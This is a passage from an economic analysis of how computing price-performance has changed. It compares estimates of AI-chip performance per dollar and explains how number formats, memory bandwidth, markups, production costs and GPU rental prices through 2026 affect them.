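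GPUs improved faster than CPUs, so the overall rate depends on how much computing moved to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on usage, so they tried three sets of weights. If GPUs made up 5% of computing by 2022, the combined cost fell by 4% a year from 2015. It fell by 13% a year with a share of 45%, based on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and by 17% with a share of 50%. The 17% figure is slightly higher than the rate for GPUs alone because the index also counts the shift from CPUs to GPUs as a gain.

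Coyle and Hampton tracked the hourly price of two popular Amazon cloud services in the UK, adjusted for inflation and hardware performance. The price fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. The timing suggests that much of the steep fall came from lower markups.

### Long series with a common ancestor

Several other studies cover the period since the 1940s, and at first sight they confirm one another. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the trend for a report on the computing needed to emulate a human brain. Muehlhauser and Rieber did so in 2014 for MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, compared their results with Nordhaus's early drafts and traced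 where the data came from:

| Series | Time for price-performance to grow tenfold | Main sources of data |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, early drafts | About 5 years | Moravec (rechecked), Knight, McCallum |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | About 5 years | Koh and Magee, who drew largely on Moravec |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS | 5.6 years | McCallum |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s | 7.7 years | McCallum |

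Two of the three studies draw on Moravec's list of machines. The third uses John McCallum's dataset, which does not appear to draw directly on Moravec, but Nordhaus took much of his data on later computers from McCallum. The three estimates of about five years are therefore not fully independent. When Sandberg and Bostrom switched from MIPS to FLOP/s but kept the same source, the yearly gain fell from 51% to 35%, a larger difference than any between the three studies' MIPS-based results.

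Averages over such long periods would agree fairly well even if some of the data were poor. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series rises by 14.2 factors of ten in 74 years. If the first machines' scores were too low by a factor of ten, correcting them would change the average time per tenfold increase only from 5.2 to 5.6 years. Agreement on the long-run average is therefore a weak test of the data, and it is little guide to the rate in any particular decade. For 2000 to 2014, Muehlhauser and Rieber's figures imply growth of about 78% a year, while even the throughput measures in Coyle and Hampton's data imply only about 45%.

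The claim that progress has been speeding up also relies on Koh and Magee's data. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues used that data in analyzing six series on computing, storage and communication, and rejected a constant growth rate for all six. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. A single jump in the growth rate around 1944, with steady growth before and after, would also lead a test to reject a constant rate over the whole period. Farmer and colleagues acknowledged that they could not use the data to distinguish between the forms of faster-than-exponential growth they considered.

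## How fast AI chips have improved per dollar, and why estimates differ

Recent estimates of the growth in computing per dollar for GPUs and other AI chips range from about 30% to 50% a year. They differ because researchers measured performance in different number formats, sampled different chips, priced them differently and fitted trends to different years.

### Four estimates

In a 2022 analysis for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu merged two datasets to get prices and speeds for 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Using peak speed in FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits, they found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and 2.95 years for "top"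 GPUs, meaning the best value for money in each month.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years. They did not take the 2.07-year estimate as evidence that AI hardware was improving faster, because its confidence interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years and AI laboratories may simply have moved to better chips as their budgets grew.

Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, looked only at leading datacenter hardware, using Epoch AI's server-based prices.

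Del Sozzo and colleagues collected 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found launch prices for 68 of them. Peak speed per dollar in FP16, the 16-bit format, rose 40.8% a year in current dollars.

Epoch AI estimated the fastest of the four rates, 49% a year, in 2026 from the sales of 24 chips by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. This was still its current figure in November 2026.

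| Source | Chips | Performance | Price | Yearly gain per dollar | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 2006–21 | Peak FP32 | Purchase price, no deflator stated | 33% | 29–36% (95%) |
| – machine learning GPUs | 26 of these | Peak FP32 | As above | 40% | 25–57% (95%) |
| – best value each month | 57 of these | Peak FP32 | As above | 26% | 22–31% (95%) |
| Rahman | Leading datacenter GPUs, as of 2024 | Peak speed | Share of server price, constant dollars | About 30% | None given |
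| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–25 | Peak FP16 | Launch price, current dollars | 41% | About 38–44% (90%) |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 24 AI chips, sales of 2023–25 | Peak operations × bits | Estimated purchase price, constant dollars | 49% | 36–66% (90%) |

(The interval for Del Sozzo and colleagues is a rough calculation from their sample size and R², assuming ordinary standard errors.)

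All four are ratio trends, since none of them regresses cost on performance as Knight did.

### Number formats and matrix circuits

A number with fewer bits is less precise, but the circuits that process it are smaller and the chip moves less data. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed. AI models work well at low precision, so manufacturers have added 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

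Since 2017, Nvidia's datacenter chips have also contained tensor cores, circuits specialized for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), the main operation in AI. Each first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in each clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps.

Short number formats and tensor cores together raised speeds far more than a new chip generation normally does. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), chips with tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast in FP16 as in ordinary FP32, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equaled about seven years of progress in FP32. On Nvidia's H100, the gain in FP16 was about 15-fold.

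Researchers have to decide whether to include this gain in the trend. Epoch AI's earlier studies fitted separate trends to ordinary circuits and tensor cores, which leaves out the jump between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues used each chip's fastest FP16 speed, whether it came from ordinary circuits or tensor cores, and used FP32 speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware. They found that FP16 speed had grown by 62% a year, compared with 36% in Epoch AI's data. FP16 speed per dollar had grown by 41% a year, compared with 30%.

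Pooling the two kinds of circuit gives the better history, since buyers did get the extra speed. But it spreads a single jump over the whole period. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that FP16 hardware and tensor cores raised FP16 speed about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain is worth 14% a year, and taking it out of their 41% would leave about 24%. (A regression gives even more weight to a jump near the middle of the period.)

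*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a trend to Epoch AI's hardware data and found that the price of FP16 performance fell by 30% a year, which means performance per dollar rose by 43% a year. The sample appears to start with Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores. From the V100 of 2017, the first chip with them, to the B200 of 2024, the price of a trillion FP16 FLOP/s fell from $92 to about $18, so performance per dollar rose by only 26% a year. Two chips are weak evidence, but this comparison and the earlier calculation both suggest that FP16 performance per dollar rose by closer to 25% a year than 40% after tensor cores arrived.

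Zheng and colleagues also refitted the same data using the shortest number format that each chip's tensor cores supported. The price of a given speed then fell by 41% a year, so speed per dollar rose by 69% a year. The chips and prices are the same, so the whole difference between 43% and 69% comes from counting an operation on a short number as equal to one on a long number.

Nvidia's own comparisons show faster improvement. Huang's law, named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the observation that AI chips improve much faster than Moore's law implies. In a 2024 version, speed grew a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, or 138% a year. However, the P100 figure is for a 16-bit format (FP16) and the B200 figure for a 4-bit one (FP4), which accounts for a factor of about four. The B200 figure also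 assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed if at least two of every four values are zero. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, before accounting for the rise in price.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate avoids most of this problem by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. US export controls on AI chips use the same measure, called Total Processing Performance. If halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, the product stays the same, so switching to a smaller format doesn't count as progress. Nvidia's B300 is an exception, which Del Sozzo and colleagues list at 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion in 4-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bits gives 36,000 and 56,000, so the chip looks 56% more powerful when the 4-bit speed is used.

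Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, which uses the B300 design, delivers about 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. But in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, no chip exceeds 2,250 trillion operations per second in FP16, which the B200 had already reached. The newer chip therefore offers little to a developer who trains models in FP16 but a lot to one who can use FP4.

The number format can change which chip offers the most performance per dollar. In 2023 Epoch AI found that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, offered the most FP32 speed per dollar, but that Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much per dollar in 4-bit integers. Our World in Data publishes its series in FP32 and warns that AI training typically uses faster formats. Using FP32 throughout keeps long comparisons consistent, but FP32 speed increasingly reflects a part of the chip that AI developers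 do not use.

### Arithmetic has outpaced memory

Every estimate in the table uses peak speed and so ignores delays in fetching numbers from memory. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to or from its memory each second. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar rose by only 7.8% a year, and memory capacity per dollar by 9.0%. On their fitted trends, a dollar bought about 470 times as much FP16 speed after 18 years but less than four times as much bandwidth.

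The growing gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth limits which programs can use a chip fully. Nvidia's C870 of 2007 could do about 4.5 operations for each byte it moved. The B300 can do about 290 in FP16, so a program that needs fewer operations per byte leaves some of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle.

Multiplying two large matrices easily meets this requirement, because the chip uses each number many times. If the matrices have n rows and n columns, the product takes about 2n³ operations. If each number moves only once, the chip reads two matrices and writes one, which is 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes in FP16. The program therefore does about n/3 operations per byte. With n = 3,000, it does 1,000 operations per byte, and the speed of the arithmetic circuits limits it. With n = 100, it does only 33, and a B300 would run at about a ninth of its peak speed.

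For a program limited by memory, the relevant rate of progress is therefore much closer to 8% a year than to 41%. Shorter formats also help, because each number uses fewer bits. A user who moved from FP32 to FP4 over the 18 years could move eight times as many numbers with the same bandwidth, which would raise the yearly gain per dollar from 8% to about 21%.

From 2016, Nvidia fitted its leading datacenter chips with high-bandwidth memory. This raised bandwidth sharply, but chips with this memory also cost more, so bandwidth per dollar rose only a little. The trend in bandwidth per dollar is also less regular than the one for arithmetic. The year explains 40% of the variation in bandwidth per dollar, compared with 90% for FP16 speed per dollar.

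Most AI training falls between these two cases. In its 2023 report, Epoch AI estimated that machine-learning training achieves 20% to 70% of peak speed, depending on the model's size and how developers divide the work among chips. Because the published rates are based on peak speed, they overstate what developers gained if this share has fallen as arithmetic outpaced memory.

### Prices, deflators and samples

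Nvidia usually doesn't publish official retail prices for its most powerful chips, and large customers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues relied on online databases and other published figures, and had to leave a third of their chips out of the per-dollar trends. Epoch AI instead estimated what buyers paid when each chip began to ship in volume, using reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. It lowered its price estimate for the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but kept a single price for every other chip, so its figures miss any later discounts on those chips. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it used procurement costs.

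Using the price of a whole server instead of a chip changes the growth rate of performance per dollar only if the two prices grow at different rates. Suppose the price of each GPU in an eight-GPU server rises from $10,000 to $30,000, while its share of the other equipment rises from $8,000 to $12,000. The GPU alone costs three times as much, but the GPU and its share of the equipment together cost only 2.3 times as much, so performance per dollar improves more when measured by server price. It would improve less if networking and cooling became a larger part of the cost.

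Inflation accounts for only a few percentage points of the difference between estimates. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025, so Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% estimate would be about 44% in constant dollars. Epoch AI's 2024 comparison used a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices, which shifts the rate by the difference between the two inflation rates.

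The choice of chips affects the estimates more. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu gave every model equal weight, including gaming cards that are cheap per operation but poorly suited to large training runs, which need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. Google used 6,144 chips to train its PaLM language model, and an H100's links to other chips carry seven times as much data as the standard connection in ordinary computers. A trend across all graphics cards therefore includes many that AI developers could not have used.

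Del Sozzo and colleagues criticized Epoch AI's earlier studies for giving too much weight to rarely used hardware, and restricted their own sample to Nvidia's datacenter chips. They still counted each model once, regardless of how many units Nvidia sold. When they used only the fastest chip of each year, FP16 speed grew 69% a year instead of 62%, but speed per dollar grew about 38% instead of 41%, because the prices of the fastest chips also rose faster.

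Estimates from broad samples of GPUs agree when speed is measured in FP32. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Martin Baily and colleagues found that the price of GPU speed fell 24% a year, using a database that covers mobile to datacenter chips and excludes tensor cores. That fall corresponds to a 32% yearly gain in speed per dollar, almost the same as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 33%.

### Flat stretches and jumps

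Epoch AI's 2026 estimate weights each chip by the money spent on it. For each quarter, it adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid for them:

**performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units) / Σ(price × units)**

This average can rise even if no chip becomes better value. In the last quarter of 2024, the H100 and the related H200 received 51% of spending and the newer GB200 received 20%. In the next quarter, the H100 and H200 received 21% and the GB200 received 47%. The GB200 delivered almost twice as much performance per dollar, so the average rose by 24%, even though the GB200's own performance per dollar barely changed and the H100's rose by less than a tenth.

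Weighting chips by spending works well for forecasting how much computing the whole industry will buy, because it reflects the chips that companies obtain. It works less well for measuring technical progress, because the average also depends on how quickly factories deliver the new generation and on export rules. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale under US export restrictions, delivered about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100 and accounted for about a tenth of spending in late 2024.

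The result depends heavily on the dates, because there are only 12 quarters of data and most of the growth came after mid-2024. The same kind of trend, fitted to Epoch AI's published figures only through the third quarter of 2024, gives growth of about 10% a year instead of 49%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower figure, 40%, because a fitted line is steeper than the average when most of the rise falls in the middle of the period. Epoch AI's confidence interval, which comes from resampling the data, measures how closely the quarters follow a line but not how much the slope would change in a period with a different number of new chip generations.

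Estimates from longer samples depend less on the start and end dates. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data cover 12 Nvidia designs, while Epoch AI's three years of data mostly reflect the move from the H100's generation to Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% is therefore a better long-run average, although it includes the jump that came with tensor cores.

The following table isolates the effect of each choice as far as the published results allow. In each row, both rates come from the same source:

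| Choice | Source | Yearly gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 or FP16 | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 31% or 41% |
| FP16 without or with sparsity | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% or 50% |
| FP16 or each chip's shortest format | Zheng and colleagues | 43% or 69% |
| All GPUs or those used in machine learning | Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 33% or 40% |
| Fastest chip each year or all datacenter chips | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 38% or 41% |
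| Current or constant dollars | Epoch AI (2026) | 45% or 49% |
| Trend to late 2024 or to the end of 2025 | Epoch AI (2026), refitted | 10% or 49% |

The estimates therefore differ mainly because they use different number formats and cover different periods. Switching from FP32 to FP16 would account for about the gap between the 2022 estimate of 33% and Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of 41%, though the samples also differ. The 2026 estimate of 49% covers a short period that includes one unusually large jump between chip generations.

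### Fixed performance, fixed budget and the missing exponent

How much a buyer gained depends on the scale exponent b, as Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 of 2016 with the GB300 of 2025 shows. Performance rose about 200-fold and the price 5.5-fold, so over nine years their logarithms rose by 0.589 and 0.189 a year. The fixed-performance rate is g = 0.589b − 0.189, and the fixed-budget rate is g/b:

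| Assumed b | Yearly gain per dollar at fixed performance | Yearly rise in performance at a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 54% |

If b is 1.2, bigger chips carry a premium, and the ratio understates progress. The number format matters here as well. In FP16, the gain in performance is roughly 120-fold instead of 200-fold, and the middle row falls from 49% to 41%. (The match with Epoch AI's 49% for 2023–25 is a coincidence, since that rate covers other years and a mixture of chips.)

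As with Knight's machines, the fixed-budget rate depends little on b when prices are stable. In Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's sample, FLOP/s doubled every 2.31 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 2.46, so the typical card's price rose by only about 2% a year. The fixed-budget rate is therefore between 30% and 33% a year for any b from 0.5 to 1.2. This makes their estimate fairly reliable for someone who spends a fixed sum on one graphics card and needs FP32, but few AI developers fit that description.

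No published study appears to have estimated b among AI chips, but related regressions exist for other products. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which avoided time dummies for desktop computers, now uses them for desktop microprocessors, in a model that covers two periods at a time. The Bureau measures quality by characteristics such as cores, clock speeds, cache and power. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance from AI language models fell five- to tenfold each year. It measures performance by scores on benchmark tests, so the result also reflects better models and software.

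The statistics that Del Sozzo and colleagues published nevertheless allow a rough estimate of b. If a quantity's logarithm grows by β a year and the year explains a share R² of its variation, the variance around the trend is proportional to β²(1 − R²)/R². For the datacenter chips, the inputs are:

| Logarithm of | β | R² | Variance around the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.138 | 0.54 | 0.0162 |
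| FP16 speed per dollar | 0.342 | 0.90 | 0.0130 |
| FP16 speed | 0.480 | 0.91 | 0.0228 |

Log speed per dollar is log speed minus log price, so its variance is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is therefore (0.0228 + 0.0162 − 0.0130)/2, or 0.0130. Dividing this by the variance of log speed, 0.0228, gives the slope from a regression of log price on log speed and year, b = 0.57. Regressing log speed on log price and year instead, then inverting the slope, gives b = 0.0162/0.0130, or about 1.25.

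These two values lie on opposite sides of 1, so the data do not show whether faster chips cost more or less per operation than slower chips of the same date. With b = 0.57, the 41% ratio trend corresponds to a gain of 15% a year at fixed performance and 27% at a fixed budget. With b = 1.25, the gains are 59% and 45%.

The calculation has several weaknesses. The R² for speed comes from all 102 chips, not just the 68 with prices, although any value from 0.88 to 0.93 would keep the lower estimate of b between 0.55 and 0.59. A bigger problem is that a single trend line misses the jump in 2017. Chips with the first tensor cores lie above the line because of new technology, but the calculation treats them as larger chips that happened to be cheap, which lowers the first estimate of b. Errors in the recorded prices raise the second. Because Nvidia set all the prices, b also partly reflects its pricing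 policy, as it did IBM's for the System/360.

Restricting the sample to flagship chips makes b harder to estimate. Among the fastest chips of each year, the year explains 98% of the variation in FP16 speed, which makes the standard error of b about seven times as large as it would be if speed and year were unrelated. The same calculation for these 18 chips gives a b close to zero. Taken literally, this would mean that the cost of a given performance had risen by more than 20% a year. The calculation gives this result because flagship prices rose steadily, with little relation to whether a particular chip was above or below the trend in speed.

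Year dummies would remove the problem of the 2017 jump if the sample contained enough cheap and expensive chips from each year. Nvidia's range has some of this variety, from small cards for running trained models to flagship chips for training them. Del Sozzo and colleagues plan to release their dataset, which would let others fit the regression directly and add memory bandwidth as a second characteristic.

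## Why the price of a chip is not the cost of computing

Estimates of trends in AI hardware mostly rely on launch prices. Epoch AI's database of more than 180 AI chips, for example, lists the release prices that Epoch could find in news coverage, price archives and similar sources. But a developer who trains a model needs completed operations, and the cost of those operations also depends on rents, electricity and how fully the software uses the hardware. Launch prices also don't reflect later changes in rent, such as the steep rise in 2026 for Nvidia's H100, which was by then four years old.

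### Four costs of one chip

A chip has at least four costs: what its maker spends to produce it, what a buyer pays for it, what a customer pays to rent it for an hour, and what its owner spends in total to keep it working.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the chip's production cost by adding up the costs of its parts. The B200 has two large processor dies, made on wafers that cost about $17,000 each, and 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory at about $15 per gigabyte. The estimate also covers the packaging that joins them, the circuit board, and spoilage, since the dies and memory are lost when a package fails its final test. Of the roughly $6,400 total, memory accounts for $2,900, packaging for $1,100, and the processor dies for less than 15%.

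Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's gross margin on the chip, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 80%. At that margin, a chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for about $32,000, or five times its production cost. The difference pays for research and software as well as profit.

The total cost of ownership adds everything around the chip. Epoch AI lists networking, storage, cooling, power equipment, the building and its land among the items that production cost leaves out. The owner also pays for electricity and staff, and has to recover the initial outlay before the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. Per hour of use:

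**hourly cost = (K × f + R) / hours used per year**

K is the initial spending per chip, including its share of the server, network and building, and R is the yearly running cost. To earn a return r over n years, the owner must recover a fraction f = r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n) of K each year. With a return of 15.6% and a life of five years, f is 0.303. Every $10,000 of initial spending adds about 35 cents to the cost of each hour of use if the chip runs all the time, and 43 cents if it runs 80% of the time.

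When cloud companies compete hard for customers, rents should stay close to this hourly cost. In a shortage they can rise far above it. Whichever figure applies, the cost of useful work is:

**cost per delivered operation = hourly cost / (3,600 × peak speed × share of peak achieved)**

Nvidia's newest system is the Vera Rubin NVL72. In *AI Value Capture*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) calculate that a cloud company must charge at least $4.92 per GPU-hour for it on a five-year contract to earn the 15.6% return typical of such projects. Their figures imply a peak speed of 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each GPU. If a developer achieves 40% of that, an hour yields 2.52 × 10¹⁹ operations, and 10¹⁸ operations cost about 20 cents. The same number of operations cost 49 cents on the older GB300, which rented for 70 cents an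 hour per thousand trillion operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore cost about $20 million on the new system and $49 million on the old one.

The 40% is an assumption, and halving it doubles the cost. Software can have a much larger effect when developers run trained models. Nishball and colleagues report that three software optimizations raised the output of a B300 running the language model DeepSeek R1 from about 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second to 14,000.

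Delivered work can therefore improve at a very different rate from peak speed. In the same analysis, the best GB300 setup produced 17 times as many tokens per GPU as the best H100 setup in 8-bit arithmetic, while its total cost of ownership was only about 70% higher, so the cost per token fell by 90%. Peak 8-bit speed per dollar of ownership cost rose by only about a third, because peak speed leaves out memory bandwidth and the fast links that join 72 GPUs in one system. Epoch AI (2026) also found a gap across the industry, with the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in one year and total computing capacity growing 2.6-fold.

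### How a markup enters the regression

If m is the gross margin, price equals production cost divided by 1 − m. In logarithms:

**ln(price) = ln(production cost) − ln(1 − m)**

A regression on chip prices cannot separate cost from the seller's margin, so its year effects understate technical progress when scarcity raises margins and overstate it when margins fall.

Suppose a seller's margin rises from 60% to 75% over three years. The price goes from 2.5 to 4 times the production cost, which adds 0.16 a year to the logarithm of the price. If the logarithm of production cost at fixed performance falls by 0.40 a year, the regression shows a fall of only 0.24. A technical gain of 49% a year then looks like 28%. If the margin fell from 75% to 60% over the same period, the same gain would look like 75%.

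This assumes the same markup on every chip. If a seller takes a larger margin on its fastest chips, the scale exponent rises instead. Knight similarly suspected that IBM and its rivals set rents by a pricing rule.

Nvidia's company-wide margin has changed little in the past two years. It was 74.6% in the quarter that ended in October 2024 and 73.4% a year later, according to Nvidia (2025). For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported 74.8%. Prices were therefore about 3.9 times production costs at the start of this period and 4.0 times at the end, so changes in markup can explain almost none of the two-year trend. A one-year trend can still be misleading, because the margin rose from 72.4% to 75.0% between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which raised prices by 10% relative to costs.

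Company-wide figures also cover networking equipment and gaming cards. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the H100's gross margin above 85% in 2024, which implies a price at least 6.7 times the production cost. Epoch AI's estimate for the B200 implies a price five times the production cost. If the two estimates are comparable, the markup fell by a quarter or more from the H100 to the B200, and launch prices overstate the technical improvement. This inference is quite uncertain because the estimates come from different analysts, and a small error in a margin of 85% changes the markup a lot.

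Companies that design their own chips avoid most of this markup, which helps explain why Google's TPU v6e delivered 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200 in Epoch AI's figures for late 2025. If the GB200 were valued at production cost, it would probably deliver more performance per dollar than the TPU, because the fivefold markup on the closely related B200 is larger than that gap. However, Google's figure still includes its manufacturing partners' margin.

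A company that switches from Nvidia's chips to its own can thus cut its hardware cost severalfold without any technical progress, but only once. Such switching may already affect market averages. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

### Memory and other scarce parts

Production costs also depend on scarcity, because they include the prices suppliers charge. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) estimated that contract prices for LPDDR5 and DDR5, two common types of memory, were on track to reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels, respectively, in the first quarter of 2026. By May, Nishball and colleagues estimated that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year.

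The high-bandwidth memory on AI chips is a separate product sold under individually negotiated contracts, so these increases do not carry over to it directly. It was already the largest component cost before the surge. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The rise reflects both higher prices and more memory per chip. The B200 has 2.4 times as much memory as the H100.

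If high-bandwidth memory doubled in price, the cost of making a B200 would rise from $6,400 to about $9,300. Nvidia could keep its 80% margin by raising the price from $32,000 to $46,500, or keep the price and let its margin fall to 71%. A price regression would show a large technical setback in the first case and no change in the second.

Nvidia seems to be absorbing some of the increase in production costs. It forecasts a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027 (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026), and Financial News (2026) reports that it expects memory costs to lower its margins. At a 71.5% margin, prices would be 3.5 times production costs, a ratio about 12% lower than in the previous quarter. This would partly shield buyers from the rise in costs, so year effects based on the prices they pay would overstate technological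 progress.

Other scarce parts have hardly changed in price. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processor dies, had not raised its prices much, even though Nishball and colleagues expected demand for its most advanced production lines to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. They think Nvidia also charges less than customers would pay. Capital spending per watt rose only from $37.4 for the GB300 system to $38.1 for Vera Rubin, although performance per watt more than doubled. They think both suppliers hold prices down because they value long-term relationships with customers, and that Nvidia also wants to avoid attention from competition authorities.

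The makers of complete servers showed less restraint and, according to SemiAnalysis, raised AI server prices in early 2026 by more than the added cost of parts. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned purchases, which left fewer GPUs to rent as demand was rising.

### What rents did from 2023 to late 2026

GPU rental prices vary. SemiAnalysis distinguishes short-term rentals, contracts of three months to about three years, and agreements of four or five years, which AI laboratories use to secure tens of thousands of GPUs at once. Providers of short-term, on-demand rentals tend to hold the listed price constant while the share of GPUs in use varies, changing the price only when too many GPUs are idle or none are left. Listed prices therefore often lag behind the market.

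Four series track H100 rental prices over different periods. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index from the data company Silicon Data. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants about one-year contracts. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives rents from the trading platform Ornn, and *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* (钛媒体) covers a price rise by the cloud company Nebius.

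| H100 series | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data index (Crosley) | $3.06, September 2024 | $2.36, June 2025 | −23% |
| One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| Ornn (정) | $2.69, August 2026 | $3.28, September 2026 | +22% |
| Nebius, on demand (钛媒体) | $3.85, September 2026 | $4.50, October 2026 | +17% |

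The rows do not form one continuous series. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Joining a transaction series to an advertised one would create a 29% jump even if rental prices had not changed.

Evidence for 2023 and early 2024 is thinner. Crosley dates a peak of $8 an hour to late 2024, but the index he cites was near $3 that September, so the $8 was probably an expensive provider's list price. Large cloud companies did cut their list prices. Amazon lowered its H100 rate by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs (2025). SemiAnalysis offers more telling evidence, reporting that by early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years before.

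Rents for newer chips also rose in 2026, though the sources disagree about how much. The investor Tunguz reports that Ornn's rent for the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later, and 정's article puts it at $6.75 in September. Market data cited by Digital Citizen show a much smaller rise, from just under $5 in January to $5.50–$5.80 in August. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

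The price of renting the same chip fell until about October 2025, then rose through most of 2026, probably returning to around its 2024 level. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's purchase price fell by 13% from 2023 to 2025.

A trend fitted on launch prices misses price changes after launch, because each chip enters the data only once, at its first price. In March 2026, a dollar spent on a one-year H100 contract bought 28% less computing than it had five months earlier. A matched-model index of rents would have shown computing becoming more expensive that year, while a regression on new chips would have shown a large gain from Vera Rubin. The index describes a customer who rents what is available, and the regression describes one who can get the newest hardware at its official price.

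Scarcity also reduces how much renters gain from a new generation of chips. In September 2026 the B200 rented for 2.06 times as much as the H100, according to Ornn, and its peak FP16 speed is about 2.27 times as high, so renters got only about 10% more peak performance per dollar. At Epoch AI's purchase prices, the similar GB200 offered 76% more peak performance per dollar than the H100, so most of the technical gain went to the companies that owned the chips.

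Nishball and colleagues calculated that a renter who needs training compute should be willing to pay up to $12.25 an hour for Vera Rubin, the rent at which an operation costs the same as on the GB300. A regression on rents would show no progress between the two systems at that rent, but a 60% fall in the cost per operation at the minimum viable rent of $4.92. The hardware is the same in both cases, and the actual rent depends on bargaining between the cloud company and its customers.

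### Market price or production cost

Market prices suit a forecast of what a laboratory can buy in the next year or two, because the laboratory has to pay them. Nishball and colleagues expect sellers to move from prices based on cost towards prices based on what computing is worth to the user, which would leave market prices well above production cost for some time. The forecaster still has to choose which market price to use. In May 2026 the GB300 rented for a little over $3 an hour on five-year contracts, less than a third of the short-term rent that EconoTimes gave for the closely related B300 in November. Large laboratories mostly use long contracts, so a jump in short-term rents affects only part of their budget.

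Even an estimate based on the right price can overstate how much computing a budget will buy, because supply may be limited. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. In such a market, a laboratory with a larger budget may still have to wait for more computing.

The argument for using production cost is that, over long periods, technical progress compounds while margins can change only so much. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50%, prices would halve relative to production cost. That would add about 7% a year to the price trend over ten years, or 3.5% a year over twenty. A trend in production cost excludes such one-time shifts, and for a company such as Google, production cost is already close to the price it pays.

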